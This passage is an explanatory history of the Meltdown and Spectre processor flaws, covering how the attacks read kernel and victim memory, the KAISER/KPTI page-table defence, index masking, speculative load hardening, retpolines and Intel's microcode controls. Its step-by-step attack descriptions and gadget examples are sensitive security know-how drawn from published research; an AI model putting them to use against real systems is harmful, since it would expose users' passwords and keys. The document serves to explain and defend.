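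Kocher blamed chip designers' priorities, telling the reporters that "the processor people were looking at performance and not looking at security." The 1995 complaint by Sibert and colleagues supports him, as does Fogh's remark that processor bugs did not pay the bills. Prescher's experience also fits, since he knew Intel's chips from the inside and needed only one evening after reading a security researcher's post. But the separation between processor design and security research had weakened by then. Academics had been publishing attacks on processor caches for more than a decade, in papers that any chip designer could read.

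A lack of tools explains well why the flaws went unnoticed for the first ten years, before the cache attacks of 2005. It explains the last three years less well, because Flush+Reload was available by then. Misplaced trust in the manufacturers explains those years better than any technical obstacle. By late 2016 the Graz researchers had the technique, the skill and Fogh's suggestion, but they didn't try it because they thought Intel could not have made such a mistake. When they changed their minds, they tested it in an afternoon.

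### Ripe, or a coincidence?

Fogh thinks the bug was "ripe". He compares research on processors to mapping an unknown country, where everyone starts from the same published map and so reaches the same frontier. He and Gruss had independently worked on the same ideas several times before, including the prefetch attack, which they later joined forces to develop. Kocher called the timing "a crazy coincidence" and saw no reason why someone could not have found the flaw years earlier.

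The four reports made within a few months were less of a coincidence than they seem, because some built on others. Prescher started from Fogh's post, and the Graz team was prompted by the companies' interest in KAISER, which resulted from Horn's report. Only Horn, Fogh and Kocher reached the idea separately in 2017, and Horn and Fogh both drew on the 2016 work on branch predictors. Lipp and colleagues published the final Meltdown paper in August 2018 with Fogh and Horn as co-authors.

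Fogh's explanation fits Meltdown best, since the studies of KASLR from 2013 to 2016 led almost directly to it. But he reconstructed this history in hindsight, and he admits that other people would pick different papers. Kocher's point is stronger for the simplest form of Spectre, which requires little more than cache timing and the knowledge that processors load data speculatively, both of which had been public for years.

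### Possible secret use

Nobody has established whether anyone exploited the faults before 2018. The discoverers answered that question on their website with "We don't know." An attack leaves no trace in ordinary log files, and antivirus software can't easily tell it from normal activity, so the lack of known cases is only weak evidence that there were none. Bruce Schneier, a security expert, told Communications of the ACM that there was no way to know whether the NSA (the American signals intelligence agency) or another country had used them. If Fogh is right, a secret discovery most likely came in the last year or two before disclosure, but if Kocher is right, an intelligence agency could have had the attack for much longer.

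## Meltdown and kernel page-table isolation

Meltdown works like the toy program that left page 84 in the cache, except that the byte comes from kernel memory, which the attacker's program has no permission to read.

### The forbidden load

Lipp and colleagues describe how the instructions pass through the processor:

1. The program asks for the byte at a kernel address. The processor translates the address, which works because the kernel is in the program's map, and checks the permission bit at the same time.
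2. The bit forbids the read. A vulnerable processor still passes the byte to the instructions waiting for it, and deals with the violation only when the load is due to retire.
3. In the meantime, the next instructions use the byte to choose one page of the attacker's 256-page array, and read it.
4. The load reaches retirement. The processor raises an exception and discards the byte and everything computed from it.
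5. The attacker finds the fast page with Flush+Reload, and its number is the secret byte.

Lipp and colleagues consider the late check a reasonable choice for speed. Ordinary programs rarely try to read kernel addresses, and the forbidden value never reaches a register that the program can read.

The exception in step 4 would normally end the program, so the attacker has to handle or avoid it. The simplest way is to start a second process that makes the forbidden read and crashes, while the first process examines the cache. A program can also install a routine that catches the exception. A faster method uses Intel's transactional memory, introduced with Haswell. If an instruction inside a transaction fails, the processor undoes the transaction and continues without raising an exception, but the trace in the cache remains. The attacker can also place the read on a path the processor takes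 only because of a wrong branch prediction, so the exception never occurs.

Steps 3 and 4 form a race condition, and if the exception comes first, the attacker usually reads a zero. On one laptop chip, an untuned attack wrongly read zero 5.25% of the time, and retrying reduced this to 0.67%. Lipp and colleagues suggest that the processor may either zero out the value after the failed check or guess a value because the data has not arrived. Fogh had proposed the first explanation in July 2017, when his own test returned only zeros.

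### What the researchers could read

The speed of the attack depends mostly on how close the secret is to the core, because nearby data arrives sooner and wins the race more often. Lipp and colleagues give a general range of 3.2 to 503 kilobytes a second, though their best averages were slightly higher:

| Location of the secret | Average reading rate |
|---|---|
| Nearest cache (Core i7-8700K) | 552 KB/s, with 0.009% of bytes wrong |
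| Third-level cache (Core i7-6700K) | 12.4 KB/s |
| Main memory, before tuning | Under 10 bytes/s on most machines |
| Main memory, after tuning | 3.2 KB/s |

Copying eight gigabytes of memory would take about four and a half hours at 503 kilobytes a second, or about a month at 3.2 kilobytes a second. Timing the 256 pages took nearly all of the attack's running time, so for these tests the researchers leaked one bit at a time, which needs only one timed read for each.

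The researchers read kernel memory on Linux versions from 2.6.32 to 4.13, on Windows 10 and on an Android phone. On Linux, they could read all physical memory, including passwords saved in the Firefox browser. On Windows, they could not read some pages because the kernel's map did not include them. They checked their Windows results against a kernel debugger. Their 2018 paper lists OS X among the systems whose entire physical memory was exposed, but describes no test on it.

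Cloud customers were at particular risk if they shared a kernel. Some hosting companies separate customers only with containers, which divide one operating system into compartments. A program in one container could read the memory of all the others. Full virtual machines offered more protection. Cyberus Technology's article *Meltdown* explains that a program could read the kernel of its own virtual machine but not the host's.

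An attacker can find useful data without copying all of memory. In their 2020 article, Lipp and colleagues describe stealing the key of VeraCrypt, a disk encryption program. They first found the kernel, then followed its list of running processes to VeraCrypt's entry. That entry leads to the process's page tables, which show where its data is in physical memory.

Besides the Intel, IBM Power and Arm processors mentioned earlier, the 2020 list of vulnerable chips includes most from VIA (a smaller maker of x86 processors), several IBM mainframe chips, and some cores designed by Apple and Samsung. The Android phone had two kinds of core, and the attack worked on the Samsung design but not on Arm's Cortex-A53. No AMD processor was vulnerable. Gruss, Hansen and Gregg (2018) explain in *Kernel Isolation* that AMD's chips also finish the permission check late, but don't let later instructions use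 the forbidden data.

### Finding the kernel

The defence against Meltdown came from work on a different problem, keeping the kernel's location secret. An attacker who finds a bug in the kernel often cannot insert new code, because processors don't execute pages marked as data. Instead, the attacker makes the kernel jump to useful fragments of its own code, which requires knowing their addresses. KASLR makes those addresses hard to guess by placing the kernel at a random location each time it starts. Linux did not turn it on by default until 2017.

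By then, researchers had published three ways to defeat it using the processor's address translation. All three depend on the kernel being in every program's map:

- **Double page faults.** Hund, Willems and Holz had a program try to read the same kernel address twice. Both reads fail, but if something is at the address, the first attempt leaves its translation in the TLB, the processor's cache of recent translations. The second failure is then slightly quicker.
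- **Transactional memory.** Jang, Lee and Kim made the forbidden access inside a transaction. The operating system never handles the error, so there is much less noise in the timing.
- **Prefetching.** Gruss, Fogh and others timed prefetch instructions, as described earlier. They could also prefetch kernel addresses until one of them brought a page of their own program into the cache, which revealed that page's physical address.

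In *KASLR is Dead* by Gruss, Lipp and colleagues, published in mid-2017, the Graz team presented KAISER, which removes nearly all of the kernel from the map while a user program is running. The name is short for "Kernel Address Isolation to have Side channels Efficiently Removed" and also refers to the emperor penguin, *Kaiserpinguin* in German, because Linux has a penguin as its mascot. The team repeated the three attacks on an Intel Skylake processor with and without KAISER:

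| Attack | Cycles without KAISER | Cycles with KAISER |
|---|---|---|
| Double page fault | 12,282 if the address is in use, 12,307 if not | 14,621 in both cases |
| Transactional memory | 226 for code, 270 for other pages, 299 if unused | 300 in all cases |
| Prefetching | 212 if the page is cached, 515 if not, 237 to 241 if there is no page | 241 in all cases |

KAISER did not address a fourth attack, which used the branch target buffer to locate the kernel in memory. KAISER's developers could not reproduce it on Skylake, and the attack's inventors had already proposed a separate fix.

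### Two sets of page tables

In 2016, researchers suggested removing the kernel from the page tables used while user code runs, but Jang and colleagues suspected that this would make computers too slow. The operating system cannot simply delete the kernel's entries whenever one core returns to user code, because another core running the same program may be working in the kernel with the same tables.

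KAISER gives each process two sets of page tables. The kernel's set maps everything. The second, called the shadow set, maps the program's own memory and a small part of the kernel. Both sets share the lower-level tables for the program's memory.

When a program calls the kernel or a device interrupts it, the processor is still using the shadow set. The first kernel instructions must switch to the full set before they can use most of the kernel's data, including any record of where the full set is. KAISER avoids needing such a record by placing the two top-level tables next to each other. Each occupies 4,096 bytes, and the pair starts at a multiple of 8,192, so their addresses differ only in bit 12. The CR3 register holds the address of the current top-level table, so clearing bit 12 of CR3 selects the full set and setting it selects the shadow set. The code can clear the bit without knowing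 whether the processor was running a user program or the kernel when it was interrupted.

Some kernel pages must stay in the shadow set because the processor uses them during the switch. They include the table of interrupt routines, the code that enters and leaves the kernel, and some data for each core. The processor also saves a few registers on a stack, an area of working memory, before any kernel code can run. The original KAISER therefore left the kernel stacks of all threads in the shadow set.

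The main threat to KAISER's speed was TLB flushing. Writing to CR3 normally empties the TLB, and the processor then has to look up addresses in memory again. Operating systems had avoided some of these lookups by marking kernel pages as global, which keeps their translations in the TLB when the processor changes page tables. KAISER could not use that marking, because leftover kernel translations would undermine the isolation. Gruss and colleagues measured a slowdown of only 0.28% and thought that Intel's processors must already be avoiding most of the flushes internally.

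### From a research patch to every major system

The team offered its code to Linux developers on 4 May 2017. Gruss (2017), in *x86_64*, presented it as an optional fix for KASLR, which many researchers considered broken. The code worked as a proof of concept but was not reliable enough for general use.

Dave Hansen, a Linux developer at Intel, posted a heavily revised version on 31 October. *KAISER* (Hansen, 2017) rejected the 0.28% figure and said that the Graz paper was wrong on some points about Linux and the hardware. Hansen's main addition was support for process-context identifiers (PCIDs), a feature that Linux could use on Intel processors from Haswell onward. The processor labels each TLB entry with the set of tables it belongs to and uses only the entries that match the current set. The TLB can therefore hold entries from both sets, and the kernel no longer has to empty it at every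 switch. Hansen wrote that the purpose of the work was to protect KASLR, although Horn had reported Meltdown to Intel three months earlier.

Much of the remaining work concerned rare situations. For example, some urgent hardware interrupts can arrive at almost any moment, including between the kernel's switch to the shadow tables and its return to the program. The routine that handles them has to restore whichever tables were in use. The developers also replaced the exposed thread stacks with small entry stacks, which the kernel uses only briefly and which hold much less data. *The current state of kernel page-table isolation* (Corbet, 2017) describes a further safeguard. The full tables mark the program's memory as non-executable, so mistakenly returning to the program with those tables still active crashes it immediately instead of going unnoticed.

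By 20 December the developers had renamed the work kernel page-table isolation (KPTI) and reached version 163, with 51 patches. Corbet wrote that Linux developers would normally debate such a fundamental change for years. Corbet (2017) reported in *Kernel page-table isolation merged* that Linus Torvalds had added KPTI to the main version of Linux by 30 December, four days before the public disclosure.

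Microsoft and Apple wrote their own versions of kernel page-table isolation. Microsoft's *KVA Shadow* (2018) describes the Windows design, which also uses PCIDs where the processor has them. On older chips without PCIDs, Windows marks the user program's pages as global instead of the kernel's, so entering the kernel no longer discards the program's translations. Programs running with full administrator rights keep the full kernel map. Microsoft reasoned that these programs could already load drivers that read kernel memory, so hiding the kernel from them would achieve little.

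Apple's version, Double Map, arrived in macOS 10.13.2. Apple's mobile devices needed a different method because their Arm processors have separate registers for the user and kernel page tables. According to Gruss, Hansen and Gregg, Apple's kernel, whenever it returns to a program, narrows the range of addresses that the kernel's register covers. This hides the protected part of kernel memory without a second set of tables.

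### Why it stops Meltdown

Meltdown bypasses the permission bit, but it still needs a translation from a virtual address to a physical one. With KPTI, the page tables in use while the attacker's program runs have no entry for most kernel addresses, so the processor cannot find the secret in memory and has no value to pass to later instructions. Lipp and colleagues tested Linux with the KAISER patch and found that Meltdown no longer leaked any kernel or physical memory.

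Meltdown can in principle still read the few kernel pages that remain mapped. Those pages hold no passwords or keys, but they may contain addresses of other parts of the kernel. One of these addresses can be enough to reveal the kernel's random placement and defeat KASLR. Lipp and colleagues suggested routing every exposed address through an intermediate piece of code at a different random location. Microsoft chose not to protect KASLR in its version, partly because the same processors were usually open to other attacks that revealed the kernel's location.

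KPTI does not protect against Spectre, in which the victim's own code reads the secret. If the victim is another program, the secret is in that program's part of the map, which KPTI leaves in place. If the victim is the kernel, it runs with its full page tables. In both cases the processor has a valid translation for the secret's address, and the code has permission to use it.

### How much of this was luck?

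Lipp and colleagues called KAISER's effect on Meltdown "inadvertent", and in 2020 they wrote that it was fortunate the operating-system patches arrived before the disclosure. The timing was certainly fortunate, because the Graz team posted its code before Horn reported Meltdown to Intel, when nobody had yet shown that the contents of kernel memory were at risk. Linux developers could also cite KASLR as a public reason for a change whose urgent purpose was still secret. Without that reason, they would have found it much harder to prepare the repair in the open.

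Engineers would probably have developed kernel page-table isolation without KAISER, but they would have started later and had less time to test it. Microsoft points out that a 2003 option for 32-bit Linux already gave programs and the kernel separate address spaces, in that case to make more memory available. Another research group developed LAZARUS, a similar defence of KASLR, at about the same time as KAISER. Once engineers knew that the permission bit could not protect kernel memory, Microsoft considered removing that memory from the map the only other widely available option.

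Meltdown and the three timing attacks on KASLR all needed the kernel to be in the user program's map. KAISER removed that condition, so a defence built for KASLR also worked against Meltdown. More importantly, and luckily, the operating system controls the map. Lipp and colleagues did not know whether a microcode update could correct the late permission check, but a software update could hide the kernel on computers that people already owned.

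## How the two original Spectre attacks work

Spectre, unlike Meltdown, makes a victim program leak a secret that the program itself is allowed to read. Kocher and colleagues described two ways of doing this. Variant 1 exploits the prediction of a conditional jump, and variant 2 exploits the prediction of an indirect branch.

### Variant 1: past the bounds check

Programs often store values in arrays, and a careful program checks that a requested position is inside the array before reading it. Kocher and colleagues use this example:

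```
if (x < array1_size)
    y = array2[array1[x] * 4096];
```

The number x comes from an untrusted source, such as a program calling the kernel. The first line checks that x is smaller than the length of array1. The second line reads the byte at position x of array1, multiplies it by 4,096 and reads array2 at the resulting position. As in the earlier toy program, the byte's value determines which of 256 pages the second read touches.

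Without the check, a caller could reach any byte of the victim's memory by setting x to the distance between array1 and that byte. If array1 starts at address 1,000,000 and a password at 1,500,000, an x of 500,000 selects the password's first letter. The attack makes the processor read that letter before the check has finished:

1. The attacker calls the code several times with valid values of x, so the branch predictor comes to expect that the check will succeed.
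2. The attacker removes array1_size and array2 from the cache, for example by reading a large amount of other data. The secret should be in the cache, where the victim's own recent use may have left it.
3. The attacker calls the code with x set to 500,000. The processor must fetch array1_size from main memory before it can compare the two numbers. In the meantime it follows the prediction and runs the second line.
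4. The read from array1 quickly returns the secret byte. If the letter is T, which computers store as 84, the processor requests page 84 of array2.
5. The value of array1_size arrives and the check fails. The processor restores its registers, but the line from page 84 stays in the cache.
6. The attacker times a read from each of the 256 pages. The fast one gives the letter.

An attacker who cannot read array2 can call the victim again with a valid x and time the call. The call tends to be faster if the byte at position x equals the secret, so the attacker can identify the secret by comparing the times of repeated calls.

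Kocher and colleagues' unoptimised program read about 10 kilobytes a second on an Intel Core i7-4650U laptop chip, with an error rate below 0.01%. It still worked with 188 simple instructions between the check and the leak, close to the 192 entries in that chip's reorder buffer. Variant 1 worked on five generations of Intel processors, from Ivy Bridge to Kaby Lake, and on AMD's Ryzen. In initial tests, phone chips with Arm Cortex-A57 and Cortex-A53 cores and Qualcomm's Kryo 280 were also vulnerable.

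The JavaScript version ran in Chrome 62. JavaScript has no instruction for flushing the cache, so the script read about 2,000 addresses spaced 4,096 bytes apart to push out the old contents. Chrome had also made its clock less precise to hinder timing attacks. The script therefore started a second thread that counted down in shared memory, and used the count as a clock.

A third version attacked Linux through eBPF, an interface that lets users load small programs into the kernel. The kernel first checks that each program is safe, but the check does not cover transient instructions. The researchers could therefore supply the vulnerable code themselves instead of searching the kernel for it.

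### Variant 2: a jump to the attacker's choice

Variant 1 needs a suitable check in the victim's code and a way to pass x to it. Variant 2 lets the attacker choose which code the victim runs transiently. The attacker chooses a gadget, a piece of existing code that leaks data if run transiently with the right inputs. The term comes from return-oriented programming, an older technique. Unlike Variant 2, it requires a software bug that lets the attacker overwrite return addresses, so that the victim jumps through a series of code fragments.

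Two instructions are enough for a gadget if the attacker controls two registers. The first instruction reads memory at the address in one register and adds the value to the other register. The second reads memory at the resulting address. The attacker uses the first register to choose which secret to read and the second to control where the trace appears in the cache. Attackers often control registers at a function call because programs leave outside data in them, even when the function ignores it. Most processes also have several megabytes of shared library code where an attacker can look for gadgets.

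For a demonstration on Windows, Kocher and colleagues wrote a victim program that repeatedly combined a secret key with the contents of a file and called the system's Sleep function. During that call, two registers held data from the file, which the attacker could choose. The researchers found a gadget in a standard Windows library that the victim and the attacking program both had at the same addresses. In the attacking program's private copy of the library, they changed the first jump of Sleep so that it led to the gadget, and ran it over and over. This left the victim's copy unchanged, but when the victim reached the same jump and the destination was not yet available, the processor predicted that the jump would lead to the gadget. The attack read 41 bytes a second. In a separate test of the training alone, the researchers redirected the victim's jump 99.7% of the time on a Haswell chip.

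The training worked across programs because branches with the same low address bits can share a predictor entry, and the predictor did not record which program had created it. Linux kernel documentation's *Spectre Side Channels* explains that this sharing also exposes the kernel, because a user program can train an entry from one of its own addresses, and a kernel branch with the same low address bits may then use that entry. The training jump can even lead to an address that the program isn't allowed to execute. The program gets an exception, which it can catch, and the prediction remains.

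Each core has its own predictor, so the attacker has to run on the victim's core, either just before the victim or alongside it as a second thread. Kocher and colleagues later used variant 2 to read a host computer's memory from inside a virtual machine at about 1,800 bytes a second, after 10 to 30 minutes of preparation.

### Why Spectre is a failure class

Kocher and colleagues attribute Spectre to the "composition of widely-used microarchitectural features" rather than to an error in one component. In variant 1, the predictor, the cache and the recovery from wrong guesses all work as designed. By contrast, the Pentium's division bug came from incorrect entries in a lookup table, and Meltdown depends on a processor passing on forbidden data.

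Kocher and colleagues argue that changing the cache would not be enough to stop these attacks. Even if transient reads never altered the cache, a read would still be fast or slow depending on what the cache already held, and the difference could delay later operations that an attacker can time. A busy arithmetic unit could also leak the secret, as mentioned earlier. Kocher and colleagues did not build these attacks, because transient reads did alter the cache on the processors they tested, which gave them a simpler leak. But researchers had already used several of these effects as side channels.

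The argument is weaker for variant 2. A predictor that kept each program's entries separate would prevent much of the training described above, so the sharing looks more like a flaw in one component. Some attacks within a single program would still work. In an interpreter, for example, one input could train the predictor to mispredict a branch while the next input is being processed.

A failure class is a family of faults that share an underlying cause and can appear in many products. Spectre is a failure class because almost every fast processor combines prediction with caches, so the weakness can arise independently in a new design. The survey *SoK* (2021) defines the family to include wrong predictions about data as well as jumps. In Spectre-STL, for instance, the processor performs a read before completing an earlier write to the same address, so the read returns the old value. Another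 variant makes the processor mispredict where a function will return.

Recent results on RISC-V, an open instruction set unrelated to Intel's and Arm's, support this view. According to SC Media's *Spectre vulnerabilities found on commercial RISC-V chips* (2026), researchers from the CISPA research centre and KU Leuven demonstrated all the major Spectre variants on SiFive's P550 and T-Head's Xuantie C910 and C920. On the C910, they read Linux kernel memory at 338 bytes a second. Existing software defences did not transfer directly to these chips.

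### Barriers and masks

Processor controls and rewritten branches can restrict the predictions that variant 2 needs. Variant 1 uses ordinary predictions inside the victim's own code, and a processor would be far slower without them. Programmers and compilers therefore have to protect the vulnerable code in each program.

The simplest protection is a barrier instruction between the check and the read, which makes the processor wait until it knows the result of the check. On Intel and AMD chips, the usual choice is lfence. When Kocher and colleagues first tested lfence, it appeared to work on Intel processors, but the manual did not define it as stopping speculation. Intel told them it would revise the definition. On AMD processors, the operating system had to change a setting before lfence would stop speculation.

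A compiler can insert a barrier after every conditional branch, but the program then loses most of the benefit of prediction. Carruth, in *Speculative Load Hardening*, reports that a large server program handled 62% fewer queries a second with such barriers. Microsoft tried to avoid this slowdown by having its compiler add barriers only where its analysis detected a danger. According to Carruth, the analysis detected only a small set of patterns that closely resembled the published examples.

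Linux developers mostly use index masking, which lets the processor continue but makes the read harmless. *Speculation*, in the Linux kernel documentation, describes a function called array_index_nospec, which takes an index and the array's length and always returns a position inside the array. The function uses arithmetic instead of a branch, so the processor has nothing to predict wrongly. For an array of 16 entries, an index of 5 stays 5, while 500,000 becomes 0. A transient read then returns the array's first entry instead of a password.

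Masking an index does not help when the check is on something other than an index. For example, when an interrupt arrives, the kernel checks whether it came from a user program. If it did, the kernel swaps the contents of the GS register so that it points to the kernel's data for that core. If the processor wrongly predicts that no swap is needed, the kernel transiently uses a value that the user program chose. Linux has barriers at these entry points and where the kernel copies data from an address that a program supplied.

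Kernel developers add these protections one place at a time, after code reviews or scanning tools find a danger there. They warn in their documentation that the protections are not guaranteed to cover every variant 1 attack.

### Protection by compiler

Chandler Carruth, a Google engineer, wanted an automatic defence for programs that nobody was likely to review by hand. Carruth (2018) proposed speculative load hardening in March in *RFC*, a request for comments sent to other compiler developers, and was adding it to the LLVM compiler by July.

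The compiler reserves a register that holds all zeros while the program is on the right path. After each conditional branch, it inserts a conditional move that sets the register to all ones if the branch went the wrong way. x86 processors do not predict conditional moves, so the move waits for the real result. The program then combines the register with the address of each risky read, or with the value the read returns. Zeros leave the address or value unchanged, while ones overwrite every bit, so the secret cannot reach the cache. To keep the register's state across function calls, the compiler passes it in the top bits of the stack pointer, which all functions already share.

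With this method, Carruth's server program lost 29% of its throughput instead of 62%. To keep the loss that low, the compiler leaves some reads unchecked, including those from fixed positions on the stack. The method also doesn't protect secrets that were already in a register before the wrong prediction.

Researchers later found that the original version of the masking did not cover every way secrets could escape, and extended it to all potential sources of leakage. *dfence* (Davoli, Grégoire and colleagues, 2026) reports that the extended version adds about 150% to the running time of a standard set of test programs, while putting barriers everywhere adds 300%.

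Davoli and colleagues propose a new processor instruction, dfence, to replace most of this bookkeeping. A programmer or compiler names one register, and the processor withholds its value from later instructions until it has confirmed all the earlier predictions that the value depends on. Instructions that don't use the register can continue. Because the processor keeps track of its own predictions, dfence also works against Spectre-STL, which software cannot detect.

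On a prototype RISC-V processor, dfence slowed the test programs by less than 1% on average. Speculative load hardening slowed them by up to 9%, and switching off the prediction that Spectre-STL exploits slowed them by up to 56%. These figures come from cryptographic programs in which the developers had marked the secrets, so they are not comparable with the 150% for general software. The researchers also wrote a checker that rejects a program if a necessary dfence is missing. Commercial chips would need new circuits to run the instruction, so it cannot protect existing ones.

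### Searching for gadgets

Without automatic protection, developers must first find the vulnerable code. Simple scanners look for known patterns, such as the two-line example, and miss other vulnerable code. More thorough tools analyse what the program could do after every possible wrong prediction, or run it on many inputs while simulating the wrong paths. Daniel, Bardin and Rezk (2021) explain in *Hunting the Haunter* that speculative paths greatly increase the number of cases to examine. Twenty branches in a row that can each go either way give more than a million paths. A compiler can also introduce vulnerabilities not visible in the source code.

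Code can also be vulnerable without matching the original two-line example. *DualGuard* (2026) distinguishes full gadgets, which read a secret and leave a trace of it in the cache, from half gadgets, which only make the forbidden read. An attacker can combine a half gadget with another technique, such as Rowhammer, which disturbs data in memory chips. A scanner that looks for both reads in the original example would therefore miss some code that attackers can use.

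A bounds check may also guard a write. *Speculative Buffer Overflows* (2018) showed that a processor can transiently write past the end of an array. The write never reaches the architectural state, but later transient instructions can use its result. If the write replaces a function's return address, the victim transiently returns to an address the attacker chose. Variant 1 can then redirect the victim to a gadget elsewhere in the program, much as variant 2 does.

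Finding a complete gadget can be hard for attackers too. In *SpecROP*, Bhattacharyya, Sánchez and colleagues observe that many programs contain few or no usable gadgets, and that some demonstrations relied on code researchers had added to the victim program. They instead chained several small gadgets that each perform part of the attack. The absence of a complete gadget is therefore weak evidence that a program is safe.

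In August 2026, AMD responded to a report by Milad Esrafilian of an attack that combines these ideas. The attack uses a transient write to replace return addresses and send the victim through a chain of gadgets. A new tool called SymSpec helps to find the gadgets. AMD's *Efficient Symbolic Execution for Reviving Arbitrary Speculative Code Execution* (2026) lists all AMD Zen processors as affected. AMD does not consider this a new vulnerability, because the attack builds mainly on variant 1, and says its existing guidance is still effective.

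AMD is right about the cause, since a barrier after the bounds check would stop the transient write. But the guidance protects code only where developers have applied it, and a better search tool can find places they missed. Kocher and colleagues warned in 2018 that nobody could know whether a given piece of code was safe on all current processors, let alone future ones. They wanted instruction sets to specify what a processor may leak, so that programmers could check their code against the specification.

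## Emergency defences of 2018

In Variant 2, an attacker steers the predictions for a victim's indirect branches, and engineers had to prevent this on chips already in use. Google's retpoline keeps a program from using the indirect branch predictor at all. Intel and AMD used microcode to add controls that restrict or flush the predictor. Linux eventually used both methods.

### A jump disguised as a return

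Paul Turner, an engineer at Google, devised the retpoline, whose name combines "return" and "trampoline". Turner explains in *Retpoline* that software can't make a processor perform an indirect jump without guessing its destination, but software can control the guess because function returns have their own predictor.

A call instruction stores the return address both on the stack, in ordinary memory, and in the return stack buffer. The stack copy determines where the program actually returns, while the processor uses the buffer copy only for prediction. A program can overwrite the stack copy without changing the one in the buffer.

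Suppose a program has to jump to the address in the register rax. In place of one indirect jump, the compiler produces this sequence:

```
        call setup
trap:   pause
        lfence
        jmp trap
setup:  mov %rax, (%rsp)
        ret
```

1. The call leads to setup. Its destination is fixed in the code, so it doesn't need the indirect branch predictor. The processor stores the address of the next instruction, trap, on the stack and in the return stack buffer.
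2. The mov instruction overwrites the address on the stack with the real destination. The buffer still contains trap.
3. At ret, the processor takes its prediction from the buffer and transiently continues at trap.
4. The instructions at trap form an endless loop that reads no data, so it can't leak a secret.
5. The processor reads the real return address from the stack and finds that the prediction was wrong. It abandons the loop and continues at the address from rax.

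The instructions in the loop are slow, but they never retire, so they add little delay. The program slows down mainly because the processor can no longer predict the jump. Where one destination is much more common than the others, a program can avoid this slowdown by checking for that destination first and jumping to it directly. An indirect call needs one more call instruction around the sequence to give the function an address to return to. The extra call also leaves a correct entry in the buffer, so the processor can still predict that return.

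Turner considered the method safe because the prediction comes from a call that the program has just made, so an outside attacker has no chance to change it. The program's ordinary returns were the weak point. The buffer has a fixed size, and Turner warned that a processor might use another predictor for them when it was empty.

### What had to be recompiled

Compilers generate most indirect branches, for example when a C program calls a function through a pointer. Intel's *Retpoline* therefore advises recompiling all the code of any program or kernel that needs protection. Programmers have to change hand-written assembly themselves, and the method is impractical without the program's source code.

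Turner didn't think most programs needed retpoline. An attacker has to know the layout of the victim's memory and have somewhere to observe the trace. Kernels and hypervisors are easier targets, because many machines run nearly identical copies and the attacking program's own memory can carry the trace.

The first public retpoline patches for Linux, *Avoid speculative indirect calls in kernel*, appeared on 3 January 2018, the day of the disclosure. They relied on a compiler option that GCC's developers had not yet released. A kernel built with an older compiler contained retpolines only in its assembly code, and Linux reported the system as vulnerable.

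Linux keeps its retpolines in one central place, and the rest of the kernel refers to them. At startup, it can replace them with ordinary indirect branches on processors that don't need the protection. Replacing them also avoids a conflict with a later Intel security feature that checks return addresses. A retpoline overwrites a return address just as a return-oriented attack does, so the feature could treat it as an attack.

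### Three new controls

Intel (2018) defined three controls for indirect branch prediction. Existing processors received them through microcode updates.

| Control | What it prevents | When a kernel uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect branch restricted speculation (IBRS) | Less privileged software, or software on the core's other thread, steering the kernel's branches | On every entry to the kernel |
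| Indirect branch predictor barrier (IBPB) | Software that ran earlier on the same thread steering later branches | When switching between programs or virtual machines |
| Single thread indirect branch predictors (STIBP) | Software on one of a core's threads steering branches on the other | While a security-sensitive program runs |

IBRS distinguishes only levels of privilege, so it protects a kernel from programs and a host from its virtual machines, but not two programs from each other. On some processors, the kernel has to write the setting again every time it is entered, even if IBRS is already on. The enhanced version in later processors, eIBRS, can stay on permanently.

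David Woodhouse, a Linux developer at Amazon, called IBRS "a vile hack" in a summary that Linux Journal's *diff -u* reprinted. He estimated that an IBPB took roughly 4,000 cycles, or about a microsecond on a fast processor. Linux needed IBPB even with retpolines in the kernel, because most ordinary programs had not been rebuilt with a new compiler and could still attack one another. To reduce the delay, one proposed patch used IBPB only when switching to programs that had disabled memory dumps, as GnuPG does.

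Intel advised against using STIBP for every program, because on existing Core processors it disabled some predictors for both threads. A kernel with IBRS switched on doesn't need STIBP as well.

### The Skylake exception

Retpolines did not fully protect Intel's Skylake processors and their close relatives, including Kaby Lake and Coffee Lake. The return stack buffer, which these processors use to predict returns, holds as few as 16 entries. If a program makes 20 nested calls, a 16-entry buffer keeps only the last 16. The processor predicts the first 16 returns correctly, but the buffer is then empty for the remaining four. For those, a Skylake processor may use the indirect branch predictor, which an attacker can train. The attacker could then redirect an ordinary return, which the retpoline method leaves unchanged.

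Other events can empty the buffer, such as a switch between programs, a deep sleep state or a system management interrupt, which hands control to the computer's firmware. Woodhouse (2018) concluded on 4 January that retpolines would be very hard to use reliably on Skylake, and said the plan was to use IBRS there.

Kernels can reduce the risk by filling the return buffer. Turner's version makes 16 calls without returning from any of them, which leaves 16 entries that all lead to harmless loops. It then restores the stack pointer so that the program continues normally. A kernel can do this after an interrupt or a switch between programs, but it can't easily detect when a long chain of calls is about to exhaust the buffer. Intel rated the risk from such chains as low, because an attacker would need far more control over the program than in an ordinary variant 2 attack.

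Ingo Molnar, one of the maintainers of Linux's x86 code, proposed counting function calls. A typical Linux kernel already had more than 50,000 tracing hooks, one at the start of each function, and code attached to them could refill the buffer whenever the count reached 16. Molnar estimated that this would add two or three cycles to each function call on Skylake and none on other processors. Woodhouse liked the idea but suspected that a complete version would be about as ugly as IBRS.

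### From private report to patch

The developers worked out these defences in public and in a hurry. Turner (2018), in *[RFC] Retpoline*, apologised to them on 4 January for the confusion around the early disclosure. The table below counts days from Horn's first report to the chipmakers.

| Date | Day | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 1 June 2017 | 0 | Horn reports Spectre privately |
| 3 January 2018 | 216 | Disclosure and first public retpoline patches for Linux |
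| 8 January | 221 | Date of Intel's microcode release with the new controls |
| 12 January | 225 | Linux developers settle the main defences for version 4.15 |
| Mid-January | About 230 | Developers start adding retpolines to older supported versions of Linux |
| 22 January | 235 | Intel tells customers to stop installing the microcode |
| 2 April | 305 | Intel cancels updates for older processors |

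Gleixner (2018), another maintainer of the x86 code, wrote on 12 January, after what he called "10 days of frenzy", that Meltdown was under control and that retpolines would mostly take care of variant 2 "if we have working compilers some day". He complained about missing documentation and said that asking eight people had produced 12 different opinions. Phoronix's *Retpoline Is Still Being Improved Upon For Intel Skylake/Kabylake* reported the start of work on older kernel versions the week after retpolines entered Linux 4.15.

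### Microcode that caused reboots

Intel's new microcode made some computers restart unexpectedly. The company acknowledged the problem in its Haswell and Broadwell processors on 11 January. Six days later it said that Sandy Bridge, Ivy Bridge, Skylake and Kaby Lake were also affected, according to a report that APH Networks reproduced.

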